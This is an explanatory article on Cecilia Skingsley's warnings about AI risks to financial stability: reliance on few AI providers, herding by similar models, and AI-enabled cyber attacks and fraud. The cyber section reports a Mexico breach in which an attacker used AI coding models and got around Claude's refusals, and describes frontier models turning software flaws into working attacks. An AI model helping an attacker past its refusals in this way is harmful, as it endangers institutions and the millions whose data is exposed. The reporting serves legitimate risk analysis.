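# Cecilia Skingsley on AI risks to financial stability: concentration, herding and cyber threats

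## Who Skingsley is and what she said about AI risk

Cecilia Skingsley is a Swedish economist and central banker who headed the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) from September 2022 to June 2025. Central banks own the BIS, which is based in Basel, Switzerland, and supports their cooperation. Its Innovation Hub builds experimental technology with them. In that job, Skingsley spoke mostly about digital money and payments, less about artificial intelligence (AI), and still less about AI's dangers. The fullest account of those dangers in her speeches is five sentences long, from a speech in Mauritius on 4 September 2024. There she named dependence on a small number of algorithm providers as a risk to financial stability, which is the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and other services under stress. She also mentioned cyber attacks,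 fraud and some ethical concerns.

According to the BIS's *Cecilia Skingsley* page, Skingsley spent two years as an analyst at the bank ABN Amro, seven as a journalist at the Swedish business daily Dagens Industri and six at Swedbank, where her posts included chief economist. She became a deputy governor of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, in May 2013 and was made first deputy governor in November 2019. She also handled the Swedish government's communications about the country's banking crisis in the early 1990s, she told the former US bank regulator Jo Ann Barefoot in *Cecilia Skingsley on how BIS Innovation Hub showcases 'art of the possible'* (2023), an episode of the Barefoot Innovation Podcast. At the Riksbank, she proposed a digital version of the krona as Swedes gave up cash.

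The BIS (2022) appointed her for five years from 14 September 2022, with a seat on its Executive Committee. On 22 May 2025 the Swedish government named her County Governor of Stockholm from 15 June. In the BIS's *Statement on the appointment of Cecilia Skingsley as County Governor of Stockholm* (2025), its general manager, Agustín Carstens, credited her with completing the Hub's expansion to seven centres and concluding more than 30 projects. In the Reuters report *Head of BIS digital currency hub leaves post early*, Jones (2025) wrote that she was leaving two years early and mentioned earlier reports that the incoming general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, would scale back the Hub. Andréa Maechler, the BIS's deputy general manager, took over in the interim, so anything the Hub has published on AI since then is not Skingsley's work.

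### What the Hub can and cannot do

The Hub dates from 2019. In *Change happens*, a speech in Philadelphia, Skingsley (2024) described it as a joint venture between the BIS and the central banks that host its centres, with almost 100 staff. A team picks a problem that central banks share, tries a technology on it, and builds a proof of concept or a prototype. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, she explained that staff typically stay for two or three years, and that many come from central banks and return to them afterwards. The Hub's six focus areas were central bank digital currencies, market infrastructure, technology for supervision and regulation, open finance, green finance and cyber security. AI was a tool used within these areas rather than a separate focus area.

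One example is Project Aurora, which tested machine learning on artificial data that imitated money laundering, according to the BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), a chapter of its Annual Economic Report. Machine learning models find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. Aurora's models trained on known laundering transactions, then estimated how likely it was that new transactions were laundering. The project compared the results when each bank used only its own data, when banks within a country pooled their data, and when banks pooled data across borders. The models performed better than the rule-based methods that most countries use, and they were particularly effective with pooled data.

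The Hub could show central banks that result, but it could not order a bank to pool its data or change a privacy law that prevented pooling. Those powers belong to national legislatures and to supervisors, the public authorities that check whether banks and other financial firms operate safely. Skingsley said in Philadelphia that the Hub's mandate was to follow and explore new technology and, "when suitable, develop public goods". Adopting the results, she said, "is not up to us". She had made the same point in her first months in the job, when she said in *Walk the Talk* (Skingsley, 2023) that the Hub shows what can be done and countries decide what should be done. No bank had to act on the AI risks she named, but she could reach people who could require banks to act, since the Hub's partners and much of its audience were central banks and supervisors.

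### Her remarks on AI before Mauritius

Skingsley's speech *Walk the Talk*, which she gave at the Bank of England on 28 February 2023, contains one sentence on AI. In it, she said she "could also mention" artificial intelligence, machine learning, decentralised finance, data harvesting and cyber vulnerability, and what they imply for the financial system. She listed AI and cyber vulnerability separately and did not suggest that one makes the other worse.

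A later passage of the speech is closer to the subject of financial stability, though it is about automated trading and does not mention AI. Central banks used to find out what was happening in a market by telephoning traders. Now machines trade with each other in milliseconds, and "there is nobody to call". Skingsley worried that central banks could no longer see what was going on, and the remedy she offered was a monitoring tool for currency markets that calculates liquidity and market risk as fast as the machines trade. She did not discuss whether the machines behave alike or might all sell at once.

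She told the same story on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that April and also described Project Gaia, which uses machine learning to pick out what companies report about their effect on the climate. She and Barefoot discussed machine learning as a useful tool and did not raise any danger from it.

Skingsley left AI out of two keynotes in the autumn of 2023, a year into the boom that ChatGPT had set off. *The changing financial system* (Skingsley, 2023), delivered remotely to a Brussels conference on 18 October, covered payments and tokenisation, the representation of money and other assets as digital tokens that can carry their own rules for transfer. *Shaping the future financial system in the public interest* (Skingsley, 2023), delivered in Washington on 28 November, was about central bank digital currencies. It discussed financial stability in terms of whether a digital currency would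 make bank runs easier. It also warned generally that new technologies, "if left unchecked", might develop without the public interest as their first priority. She did not mention AI when answering questions afterwards either.

In *Sharper supervision in an era of technology races*, a speech delivered in London on 15 April, Skingsley (2024) briefly cited "the role of AI" as one example of a world growing more complex. She then turned to suptech, the technology that supervisors use in their own work. The speech also mentions large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a tool for analysing climate risk.

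On 7 May 2024, Skingsley held a public conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari titled "AI and the evolution of financial systems". Her BIS page lists nine videos and five podcasts, and this conversation, which appears as both, is the only one with AI in its title. The summary of BIS's *In conversation with Yuval Noah Harari* describes the subject as the potential effects of future technologies on society and the global financial system, and includes no particular warning from her.

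Seven weeks later the BIS published its chapter on AI, with a press release, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), that quoted Skingsley on the benefits of AI. She said central banks took up machine learning early and are therefore well placed to use AI on large amounts of unstructured data. Her examples were Aurora and Project Raven, which applies AI to cyber resilience. In the same release the BIS, not Skingsley, cautions that AI may amplify "herding, runs and fire sales".

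### The Mauritius speech

Skingsley (2024) gave the speech *The transformative power of innovation in the financial system* on 4 September 2024, at the opening of the Bank of Mauritius's own innovation hub. She congratulated the bank and offered it advice. She discussed two technologies, first tokenisation and then AI.

Skingsley began the part on AI with its uses, noting that commercial banks already used algorithms to advise customers and assess loans. Supervisors had adopted such tools too. In a survey across 50 jurisdictions, more than 90% of the institutions had deployed some form of suptech, most often for regulatory reporting, assessing risk and automating their own processes. Citing "insights from our most recent BIS Annual Economic Report", she said recent AI differed in the data it could use. Newer models can find patterns in text and other material outside neat tables, which could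 help central banks compile statistics, analyse the economy, supervise banks and oversee payments. Her examples were Aurora, Gaia and experiments in estimating the current state of the economy before official figures arrive.

She spent about 300 words on this before saying that "of course" AI also introduces new risks. Her passage on those risks is fewer than 60 words long.

Her first concern was financial stability, because of "reliance on a concentrated small number of algorithm providers". Her second was cyber security, because advances in AI could open up "novel and more sophisticated dimensions" of cyber risk and of cyber-enabled fraud, which is deception for money that criminals carry out or scale up with digital tools. She last raised "ethical concerns regarding data use, algorithmic bias and fairness".

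Skingsley gave no probabilities, named no company and described no crisis. She did not say how one provider's failure would spread from bank to bank, or which kinds of fraud she had in mind. She did not rank the risks, unless the order she listed them in counts as a ranking. In the sentence after the list, she turned to the remedy, coordinated action among central banks.

Skingsley gave the least detail on ethical concerns, but the BIS chapter gives an idea of what they involve. A model trained on past lending can learn the biases in those records and keep refusing credit to the same groups, or shut some people out of insurance. Financial firms also hold growing volumes of personal data that they must keep private. In a survey cited in the chapter, US households trusted generative AI less than services operated by people, especially in high-stakes areas such as banking. These concerns are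 mainly about harm to customers. A bank can turn down borrowers unfairly for years without endangering the financial system, and Skingsley used the words "financial stability" only about the reliance on few providers.

A disclaimer below the published text states that the views are her own "and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member institutions". The same disclaimer accompanies her 2023 speeches and the other 2024 ones. It is routine for officials, but it matters a little more than usual here because she was openly drawing on a BIS report while speaking for herself, so her views can't simply be attributed to the BIS, or the BIS's views to her.

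### After Mauritius

Skingsley did not expand on the warning in her later remarks. In Philadelphia on 23 October 2024, she called AI an important area for the Hub and an obvious example of an innovation that central banks must understand to set interest rates. She noted that financial stability analysts increasingly study how financial and operational risks interact, with technology as "a significant variable", but she did not apply this to AI.

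*Cecilia Skingsley on monetary policy tech and a unified ledger*, an interview published by Central Banking and Risk.net, is billed as covering AI's "black box problem", the difficulty of explaining how a model arrives at its output. In it, she said the Hub had added technology for monetary policy to its work because central banks kept asking it to explore AI tools, mainly for forecasting.

By the following spring, Skingsley's main theme was crime. In *Working together to ensure financial integrity*, a speech in London on 27 March, Skingsley (2025) said that most fraud in Europe appeared to be cyber-enabled and that criminals exploit technology to stay ahead of the law. She discussed AI as a means of catching them.

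Her last known appearances on the subject as Hub head were at the Point Zero Forum (2025), a finance and technology conference held in Zurich from 5 to 7 May, weeks before she left. The agenda in the BIS's *Charting new horizons in central banking* (2025) lists her as moderator of a panel on AI and data on the first afternoon. She also spoke in a fireside chat with the law professor Ross Buckley. The synopsis of the Point Zero Forum's *State of Innovation in Central Banking* lists agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) among the developments "set to transform the capabilities of central banks", but it mentions no risks.

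### Where the warning about herding comes from

Herding means that many market participants act alike at the same time, in this case because their models or data are similar. The warning about it comes from the BIS chapter Skingsley relied on. She did not name herding in Mauritius or in any of the other speeches from 2023 to 2025 described above.

She followed that chapter closely, and her call for central banks to share "knowledge, data, best practices and AI tools" repeats its wording. On concentration, she differs from it slightly. The BIS calls reliance on a few providers of AI models an operational risk, because if a provider fails or is attacked, the firms that depend on it are exposed. In a neighbouring paragraph, it links "financial stability risks" to market participants' reliance on "the same handful of algorithms", which could make herding, runs and fire sales worse. Skingsley's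 sentence combines the cause from the first point with the consequence from the second.

Skingsley may have been referring to both concentration and herding, with the phrase "algorithm providers" alluding to herding. Or she may have meant only what she said, that a system relying on a few suppliers is fragile. Her wording fits either reading. She can fairly be quoted on concentration, but a quotation about herding should be attributed to the BIS.

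## Dependence on a few AI providers and herding by similar models

Concentration and herding are easy to confuse because both can cause trouble at many financial firms on the same day. Concentration is a risk because when a supplier fails, all the firms that rely on it lose a service. Herding can happen even when every system works as its designers intended, if the systems are so alike that firms sell, stop lending or withdraw money at the same time. A backup supplier can protect a bank against a supplier's failure but not against herding. Skingsley's phrase "algorithm providers" could cover both risks. A later speech by a BIS official, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence and digital finance* (Zhang, 2026), described them as separate channels of risk.

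### When a shared supplier fails

Suppose a bank checks payments for fraud with an AI model rented from a developer, which runs it in a cloud company's data centre. If the data centre loses power, the checks stop. The bank can then hold the payments, let them through unchecked, or have staff check them one at a time, which is slow. If it holds them, the people expecting the money don't receive it, including customers of banks whose own systems are working. When only one bank is affected, its customers can often pay from an account elsewhere, but if most banks rent the same model, payments from those other accounts may be held up too.

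Banks may still have good reason to share a supplier, because a large specialist will often run a system better than a bank can. In an invented example, ten banks run their own systems, each of which is down 1% of the time (about 88 hours a year), independently of the others. All ten then move to one provider that is down 0.2% of the time (about 18 hours a year). Each bank's downtime falls fivefold, so a supervisor who examined the banks one by one would see only an improvement. But the chance that all ten are down at a given moment rises from 10^-20 (0.01^10, or effectively never) to 0.2%.

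In the illustration, the chance that at least three of the ten banks are down together also rises, from about 0.01% to 0.2%. The 10^-20 figure understates the risk under the old arrangement, since real banks already share power grids and operating systems. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines, and technicians had to fix each one by hand. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) use this case, which did not involve AI, to show what happens when a critical service has too few suppliers. They wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole.

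Now suppose five of the ten banks switch to a second provider that is just as reliable. If the two providers fail independently, the chance that all ten banks are down drops to 0.0004%. But it may hardly drop if both providers rent space in the same data centre, so the risk also depends on the providers' own suppliers.

### The layers behind an AI service

Two BIS economists, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide AI supply into five layers.

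The bottom layer is the specialised chips that do the computing. Nvidia had over 90% of that market, partly because most programmers have learned to use the software that comes with its chips. Trouble at a chip maker would probably affect banks slowly, because chips already installed would keep working.

A cloud outage would affect them all at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had nearly three-quarters of the cloud market, and customers who want to leave have to pay to move their data out.

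Training data, the third layer, is less concentrated, but public data is running short, which favours companies with private data from their own users. The BIS chapter of 2024 uses the term "data gravity" for the cycle in which a company with more data can build a better tool, which attracts more users, who then produce more data. Bad training data could put the same error into many models.

The next layer is foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. Gambacorta and Shreeti count more than 300 of them, built by only a handful of firms, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in the lead at the time. The last layer, applications, offers the most choice, but a bank that buys from two software vendors may find that both products run on the same model.

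The big technology companies also work across several layers. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI committed OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition. A bank might therefore count a model supplier and a cloud supplier as separate risks when a single failure could disable both.

How much harm an outage would do depends on what banks use AI for. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites UK surveys in which third parties supplied 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. But the firms rated only about 16% of the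 third-party uses as highly material. These figures suggest that losing a model provider in 2024 would have been a nuisance for most firms and a serious problem for some. However, the firms rated their own uses, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, offer some protection because a bank that runs its own copy can keep using it when the developer's servers go down. But if many banks run copies of the same model, those copies may all give the same answer.

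### When every system works

The BIS chapter warns that shared algorithms could make herding worse because they increasingly act without a person's approval, and they act faster than any person could. It lists runs, fire sales (selling assets quickly for whatever the owners can get) and liquidity hoarding (keeping cash instead of lending it) as possible results.

Herding could start with a bad inflation figure. Models at many funds raise their estimates of losses on the same bonds, and the funds sell. The price falls, every model takes in the lower price as new data, and some funds sell more. The bonds are also collateral for loans, so lenders, guided by their models, ask borrowers for more cash. Banks' models forecast a cash shortage and recommend holding on to cash just when borrowers need it most. Investors who notice the strain withdraw their money, and the funds have to sell again to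 pay them. All this could happen without any AI supplier failing, and each decision might look sensible to the firm that made it.

The BIS says this could happen but does not estimate how likely or how large it would be. Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's head of research, spoke on the chapter's subject at the bank's annual meeting five days after the chapter came out. The BIS summary of his speech refers to AI's implications for financial stability only in general terms, so the detailed argument about herding is best credited to the chapter.

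Some of this dependence and herding predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers of risk management systems have more than half the market. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down within minutes, and they recovered almost as fast. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such crashes have done limited damage so far, but they worry that AI could bring similar speed to parts of the financial system that still move slowly.

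A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how an average can hide the danger. One hundred funds each have a 5% chance of selling on a given day. On average, 5 sell, whether they decide independently or all follow one model. If they decide independently, between 3 and 7 sell on most days. If they all follow one model, none sell on 19 days out of 20, and all 100 sell on the other day. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 2.2 in the first case and 21.8 in the second. The funds' usual buyers can handle 7 sellers but may be unable to handle 100.

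Real funds would fall somewhere in between. With n funds, a selling probability p and a correlation ρ between any two funds' decisions, the standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]).

With 100 funds, a correlation of just 0.1 between their decisions raises the standard deviation from 2.2% of the funds to about 7.2%. Increasing the number of funds to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation from 2.2% to 0.7% if they decide independently, because individual decisions cancel out. At a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from 7.2% to 6.9%, so a market with many participants can still have little diversity.

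Cecchetti and colleagues analyse concentration and model uniformity separately. They name five sources of systemic risk: assets that firms can't sell as fast as their customers can withdraw money, shared exposures, links between institutions, services without substitutes, and borrowing that magnifies booms and busts. They judge that concentration and uniformity each contribute to four of the five. They caution that this count doesn't measure danger, since a feature that contributes to two sources could do more harm than one that contributes to four.

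### What authorities can measure

Authorities know much more about which companies supply AI to banks than about whether banks' models behave alike. An FSB survey of its members in early 2025 received 28 responses. Many authorities asked firms about AI supplied by third parties. Only a few collected any information on correlated behaviour in markets, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI data annually, and none collected it more often.

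Even the data on suppliers is incomplete. Some firms call a bought model "third-party" after adapting it, while others call it their own, so the same model can count as a dependency at one bank and not at another. The FSB offered no direct measure of herding, such as stress test results or data on how models interact. It suggested substitutes, such as the number of institutions using each widely used model. It also found "little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, but this is weak reassurance because so few authorities are looking.

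The FSB report cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were already using one provider for its outages to show up in market data, though it doesn't show whether they had been trading alike.

By mid-2026 central banks were starting to run their own experiments. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed trading by AI agents at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She said that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives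 had drifted from the ones people gave them.

Breeden said the Bank was working with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could drive herding. In the simulated market described in the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), large language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the models interpret information and allocate money, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. Breeden reported no results from the project, which the BIS announced a year after Skingsley left.

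### Experiments on herding by AI agents

The most detailed evidence against the herding warning comes from two Federal Reserve economists. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. Hansen and Lee replaced the traders with language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

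The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each gets a private signal about the asset's value, which is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, seeing the earlier trades and a price that adjusts to them. In each period, traders say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Someone who would buy in both cases is ignoring their own information. Hansen and Lee call this herding if most earlier traders bought, and contrarian trading if most sold.

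In one version of the game, following your own signal is always the best choice. In the other, the price adjusts too little to earlier trades, so following the crowd is sometimes better.

| Share of decisions | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, crowd never worth following | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, crowd sometimes worth following | 51% | 97% |
| Traded one way whatever the signal, crowd never worth following | 19% | 9% |
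| Traded one way whatever the signal, crowd sometimes worth following | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version, even the one where following the crowd would have been profitable in about 37% of their decisions. The 9% in the table were all contrarian trades.

This was partly due to bad reasoning. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and an agent with a bad signal still bought. It had estimated a value of 30 from the signal alone, ignoring the information in the earlier sales. Combining the signal with the price gives a value of about 7, so it should have sold.

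Other laboratory evidence supports this. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI agents usually traded near the asset's fundamental value in the kind of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes, whether the agents all used the same model or different models competed.

The BIS, though, is worried about herding that can occur without firms copying each other, when many of them feed the same information into similar models. Hansen and Lee say they did not test this. Their agents received separate signals, so following those signals kept them from herding. If every agent received the same signal and still followed it 97% of the time, almost all of them would make the same trade. The people in the experiment, who followed their signals about half the time, would have made more varied trades.

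In one variation, which comes closer to the BIS's concern, Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong trade in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have made wrong trades at the same time, even though none had malfunctioned.

Two papers from 2026 give more reason for concern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites work in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Hansen and Lee used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may understate how similar today's models are.

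Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told a panel in May 2026 that his simulated market began to move in step once adaptive AI made up about 6% of it (Atlanta Fed, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026). He called his simulations "purely experimental stuff", and the 6% figure depends on agents that can watch the whole market in real time, so it is worth testing but is a poor basis for rules.

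### Do different prompts, data and objectives help?

Two funds can rent the same model and use it differently. Whether their trades then differ seems to depend on what each fund changes.

Giving the model a different character made little difference. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act like a human driven partly by greed and fear, and others to act as a professional trader or a robo-adviser, and the results were very similar. Telling agents when following the crowd would be profitable had a much larger effect. In the version of the game where herding was sometimes profitable, it rose from zero to 47% of decisions. Instructions can therefore change what a model does, but firms that all instruct it to maximise profit may push it in the same direction.

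Using different data looks like a more promising way to limit herding. On the same panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault said that people using the same algorithm may get different signals if they feed it different data. He knew of a marketplace with more than 4,000 data sets for investors to choose from. But he said he had not researched how this affects herding, and he saw an opposing effect, because trading algorithms produce market data that other algorithms then use. In a crisis, when every price is falling, that shared data could easily outweigh private data such as a fund's satellite images of car parks.

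Objectives could matter even more, although the experiments provide less evidence about them. A fund that must repay investors tomorrow and a pension fund that pays out in 20 years can accept the same forecast and make opposite trades. The FSB lists shared time horizons and objectives among the factors that could make institutions behave alike. A shared model is less dangerous if long-term investors are free to buy when others sell, but different objectives won't help in a sell-off if risk limits force those investors to sell too.

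Hariom Tatsat of Barclays suggested on the panel that firms use models from several vendors. This is a sensible way to protect against an outage, provided the vendors don't depend on the same cloud. It is less certain to protect against herding, given the finding that capable models from rival companies can be more alike than weak ones from the same company. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

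## AI-enabled cyber attacks and fraud

Cyber attacks and fraud are deliberate, whereas outages and herding can happen without anyone intending harm. Attackers and fraudsters choose their target and timing, and can try again if they fail. In Mauritius, Skingsley warned that AI could make both cyber attacks and fraud more sophisticated, but she did not say how. In 2024, the most likely way seemed to be better deception, such as fluent scam messages and copied voices. Two years later, financial authorities worried more about AI that finds software flaws and uses them to break in.

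### Deceiving people and breaching systems

Suppose a woman gets a phone call in what sounds like her son's voice, asking for money, and she sends it. Her bank's systems have worked correctly, because she ordered the payment herself with the correct password. The bank might have noticed something odd about the receiving account, but it had no security flaw to fix. In a breach, by contrast, an intruder gets into the systems of a bank or its supplier and can then steal data, change records or shut down a service.

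Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and code, can aid both cyber attacks and fraud. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* that it lets criminals pose more convincingly as people from other backgrounds or speakers of other languages. It can also write new variants of malicious software that automated defences are less likely to recognise.

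A cyber breach is a more obvious threat to financial stability than fraud because it can stop a bank from operating. Fraud mostly hurts its victims one at a time, and a bank can usually keep operating while it deals with their losses. The two overlap when criminals trick an employee into giving them access. Skingsley noted in her London speech of March 2025 that fraudsters and cyber criminals often use similar methods, such as phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

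### Cost, speed and skill

*A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), estimates that a full AI-run attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. An attack would cost about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

Those prices are per attempt, and attempts often fail. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to take over. Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten attempts, at a cost of roughly $8,000 to $17,000 per success. Weaker models may be cheap partly because they rarely get that far. In a test with 898 real software flaws, Mythos Preview turned 157 into working attacks, while Anthropic's earlier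 Claude Opus 4.6 managed 15. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, reports these results with the caveat that the simulated networks had no active defenders and were smaller than a real company's.

The speed of AI-enabled attacks may matter more than their price. According to the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and AI can now do it in minutes or hours. In a hypothetical example, a software maker announces a flaw and issues a fix, or patch. Attackers need 14 days to exploit the flaw, and a bank needs 30 days to test and install the patch, so the bank is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to an hour, the bank is exposed for almost the whole 30 days. The bank could skip some of the testing, but a faulty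 update can also bring systems down, as one from CrowdStrike did in 2024. The ESRB expects banks to face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

A case in Mexico suggests how much skill AI can replace. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on as many as 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did much of the technical work, including an analysis of data from hundreds of servers that would normally take a team. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. A person still directed the campaign, and ordinary precautions such as patching could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. The attacker used models that anyone could buy, months before Mythos.

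### How one incident spreads

Banks make many payments with money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100 million, B owes C 100 million and C owes A 100 million, and each has 20 million in cash. Normally they can settle everything by passing the cash around. Then an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not send them. B pays its 20 million to C, which then pays its 40 million to A. A now holds all 60 million and can't send it, so B and C miss payments even though neither was attacked.

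An attack on a shared supplier could put many banks in A's position at once. It could also be harder to recover from than the data centre failure in the previous section, because an intruder may have changed the records or damaged the backups. After a power cut, a bank can generally restart its systems and trust its records, but after an attack it has to work out which balances are right before it can safely reopen.

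After a cyber attack, customers can't see which banks are affected, so they may withdraw money from sound ones too. Britain's National Risk Register includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure and restoring it could take years, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. Doubts about account balances could then set off widespread withdrawals. This is a planning scenario, and nothing like it has happened. But it explains why Olli Rehn, governor of the Bank of Finland and first vice-chair of the ESRB, treats cyber security as a matter of trust as well as technology. He writes in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* that trust is "easy to lose, but difficult to rebuild".

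### What central banks expected in 2024

The BIS surveyed central banks about generative AI and cyber security before Skingsley spoke in Mauritius. In January 2024, 32 members of a group for central banks' heads of information security responded, and Aldasoro and colleagues published the results that May.

Three-quarters of respondents agreed, at least partly, that AI could bring their organisations more benefits than risks. Compared with traditional methods, 44% rated AI effective or very effective at identifying and responding to threats, and another 41% rated it moderately effective. But 96% rated the risk of using it in cyber security at 5 or more out of 10. Only 19% had a strategy for adopting AI, and the highest-rated challenge was finding people who understood both AI and security.

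The survey's estimate that 71% of respondents already used generative AI is probably too high, because the question was about "AI systems" and central banks had used older kinds of machine learning for years. The survey also had 32 respondents, so each answer moves a result by about three percentage points.

At the time, central banks' greatest concerns about using AI in their cyber defences were social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information) and unauthorised disclosure of data. The paper mentions that attackers could use AI to discover weaknesses in a network, but only as one item in a list. Skingsley's reference to "novel" cyber risks was broad enough to include what came later.

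### Raven, Aurora and cooperation across borders

Skingsley usually presented AI as a defence. Project Raven uses it to help authorities and financial firms assess cyber security and resilience in their jurisdiction while spending less on reporting and analysis. These assessments could show a supervisor where defences are weak before an attack, but Raven was not built to stop an attack in progress.

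Skingsley's London speech was mainly about money that criminals had already obtained. She cited estimates that more than $3 trillion in illicit funds moves through the financial system each year and that authorities recover less than 1% of dirty money. She concluded that spending was growing but results were falling short. The sources in her footnotes weaken this case. The $3 trillion estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime, and the 1% estimate comes from a 2014 United Nations factsheet, which is too old to judge whether the past decade's spending has worked. She gave no estimate of how much of this crime involves AI.

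Her argument for cooperation doesn't depend on those figures. Suppose a gang steals €90,000, splits it among nine accounts at banks in three countries and then gathers it in a tenth account. Each bank sees a customer receive €10,000 and pass it on, which may look ordinary. A rule that flags payments above €15,000 would miss all of these transfers. Spotting the pattern requires seeing the payments together, which no single bank or national authority can do.

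Project Aurora supports her argument, since its models were particularly effective when banks pooled their data. Banks can't simply share customer records, so Aurora also tested technologies that protect privacy. Skingsley mentioned federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned, and multi-party computation, which lets banks calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs.

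Aurora's transactions were artificial, so the project is better evidence of which method works best than of how many real launderers that method would catch. Real criminals adapt once they know what banks look for. Because laundering is rare, a model that does well in a test can also overwhelm a bank's investigators with false alarms. If 100 payments in a million are laundering, a system that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest payments, about one alert in 12 is correct.

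Two other Hub projects covered different stages of a payment. Mandala automated the legal checks on cross-border payments and produced cryptographic proof that a bank had done them. Hertha, still under way when Skingsley spoke, looked for suspicious patterns across a whole payment system using only a few data points on each payment. All these projects could help banks trace stolen money, including money taken through the imitated phone call, but would do little against an intruder who wants to shut a bank down.

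### The warnings of 2026

Financial authorities became much more alarmed after Mythos. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. On 7 July the ESRB published a formal warning about frontier AI models, its term for advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence.

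In its warning, the ESRB concedes that AI will strengthen defences, but expects this to take a few years, with higher risk in the meantime. It says there is no "fully effective mitigation framework" for attacks that hit many institutions at once. It is also concerned about unequal access. Most leading AI developers are outside the EU, so European banks could get the best defensive tools late, and small institutions may lack the money or specialists to use them. A weak institution could then endanger stronger ones connected to it. In the report behind the warning, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use is limited, but finds the available evidence consistent.

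On 31 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. He asked governments to support the safe release of models worldwide. He also wanted financial firms to prepare for several institutions failing at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines ("bare metal").

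Skingsley listed dependence on a few providers and cyber risk as separate concerns. Bailey connected them, arguing that "highly concentrated third-party service providers" made a system-wide disruption more likely, as Martin reports. Bailey's letter and the ESRB's warning focus on attacks against systems, so they provide little evidence for or against the other part of Skingsley's cyber warning, which concerns fraud.

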